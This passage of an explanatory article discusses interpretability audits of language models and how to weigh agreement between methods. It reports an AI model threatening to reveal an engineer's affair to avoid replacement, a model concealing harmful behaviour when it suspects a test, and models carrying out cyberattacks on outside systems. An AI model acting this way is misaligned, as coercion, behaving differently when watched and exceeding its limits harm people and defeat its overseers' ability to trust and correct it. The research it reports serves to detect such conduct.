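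The NLA also failed a check where part of the answer was known. In Anthropic's blackmail test, Opus 4.6 can try to avoid replacement by threatening to reveal an engineer's affair. The model voiced suspicion of a test more often than the NLA detected it. Sampling explains part of the gap, since a sample of 50 tokens can easily miss one remark in a response of several thousand. But even at tokens right next to the remark, the NLA's descriptions didn't mention a test. A low rate of detected suspicion is therefore poor evidence that a model has none.

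*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* used the Jacobian lens to find signs of the same problem in Claude Sonnet 4.5. During safety tests, the lens's readouts included words such as "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed the representations of these words, the model sometimes showed harmful behaviour that it had otherwise concealed.

Anthropic had found something similar earlier with a simpler method. According to Smith and other members of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, Sonnet 4.5 scored an unexpected 0% for misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests. When researchers subtracted a direction for test awareness, which they had obtained from a single pair of prompts, the rate rose to about 8%. The lens and the pair of prompts are different ways to find a direction, so the similar results support each other. But both experiments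 alter the model's activations, and the DeepMind team warns that it is hard to tell whether such an intervention removes suspicion or causes the bad behaviour through side effects.

### The limits practitioners describe

Most of these audit findings concern a few tokens in a short conversation. In their December 2025 statement, Smith and the DeepMind team wrote that most interpretability techniques work poorly on the behaviour that matters most today, which involves large models, complex environments, long chains of thought and models acting as agents. An explanation of a single token also leaves out the effects of tool results and the random sampling of each token.

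They also think a near-complete account of a model's workings is far out of reach. SAEs leave errors that show no sign of disappearing, and self-repair prevents interventions from giving clean results. They value tasks with deliberately trained faults as a source of known answers.

Yet they warn that researchers can tune their methods to such tasks. A lie detector that recognises only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss a strategic lie. Auditors could likewise miss hidden objectives if they keep practising on models that learned their objectives from explicit documents.

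A year later, Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's interpretability team now has to help explain real incidents, including cyberattacks the company's models carried out on outside systems. These investigations often depend on what a model was thinking when it acted. Meanwhile, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Lindsey concludes that tools for monitoring activations are now more urgently needed, and that researchers need to evaluate and improve them as well as deploy them.

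### What agreement between methods can establish

How much a second method adds depends on whether it could make the same mistake as the first. Suppose an investigator gives a hypothesis about a model a 10% chance of being true, and uses a tool that supports true hypotheses of this kind 60% of the time and false ones 20% of the time. If the tool supports the hypothesis, the odds triple from 1:9 to 3:9, and the probability rises to 25%. If a second, equally accurate tool also supports it and makes its mistakes independently, the odds triple again and the probability reaches 50%. If the second tool always repeats the first one's mistakes, the probability stays at 25%.

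Two tools that read the same activation are seldom fully independent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that SAE features generally supported the NLA's claims, but the features tend to be broader than the claims, so both tools could have picked up only the topic of the text. A good reconstruction score is even weaker evidence for the claims, because a description can identify an activation without being true, as Šekrst and Geld point out.

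Evidence from outside the activations can count for much more. Suppose the investigator who puts the hypothesis at 25% predicts a specific error in the training data. Suppose also that a search would find that error 90% of the time if the hypothesis were true and 3% of the time otherwise. Finding it multiplies the odds by 30 and raises the probability to about 91%. This is why the wrong-language case is more convincing than the macro case. The calculation assumes the investigator made the prediction before searching. Training data contains many errors, so someone who looks for anything unusual will probably find something.

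Agreement between methods also supports only the findings they share. For the rigged calculator, the NLA and the attribution graph both indicate that the model had computed 491 beforehand. For Sonnet 4.5, the readouts and interventions both indicate that representations related to testing affect its behaviour. Neither result gives a complete list of the model's reasons. If several tools find nothing, the model may have no hidden motive, or it may have one in a form none of them can read.
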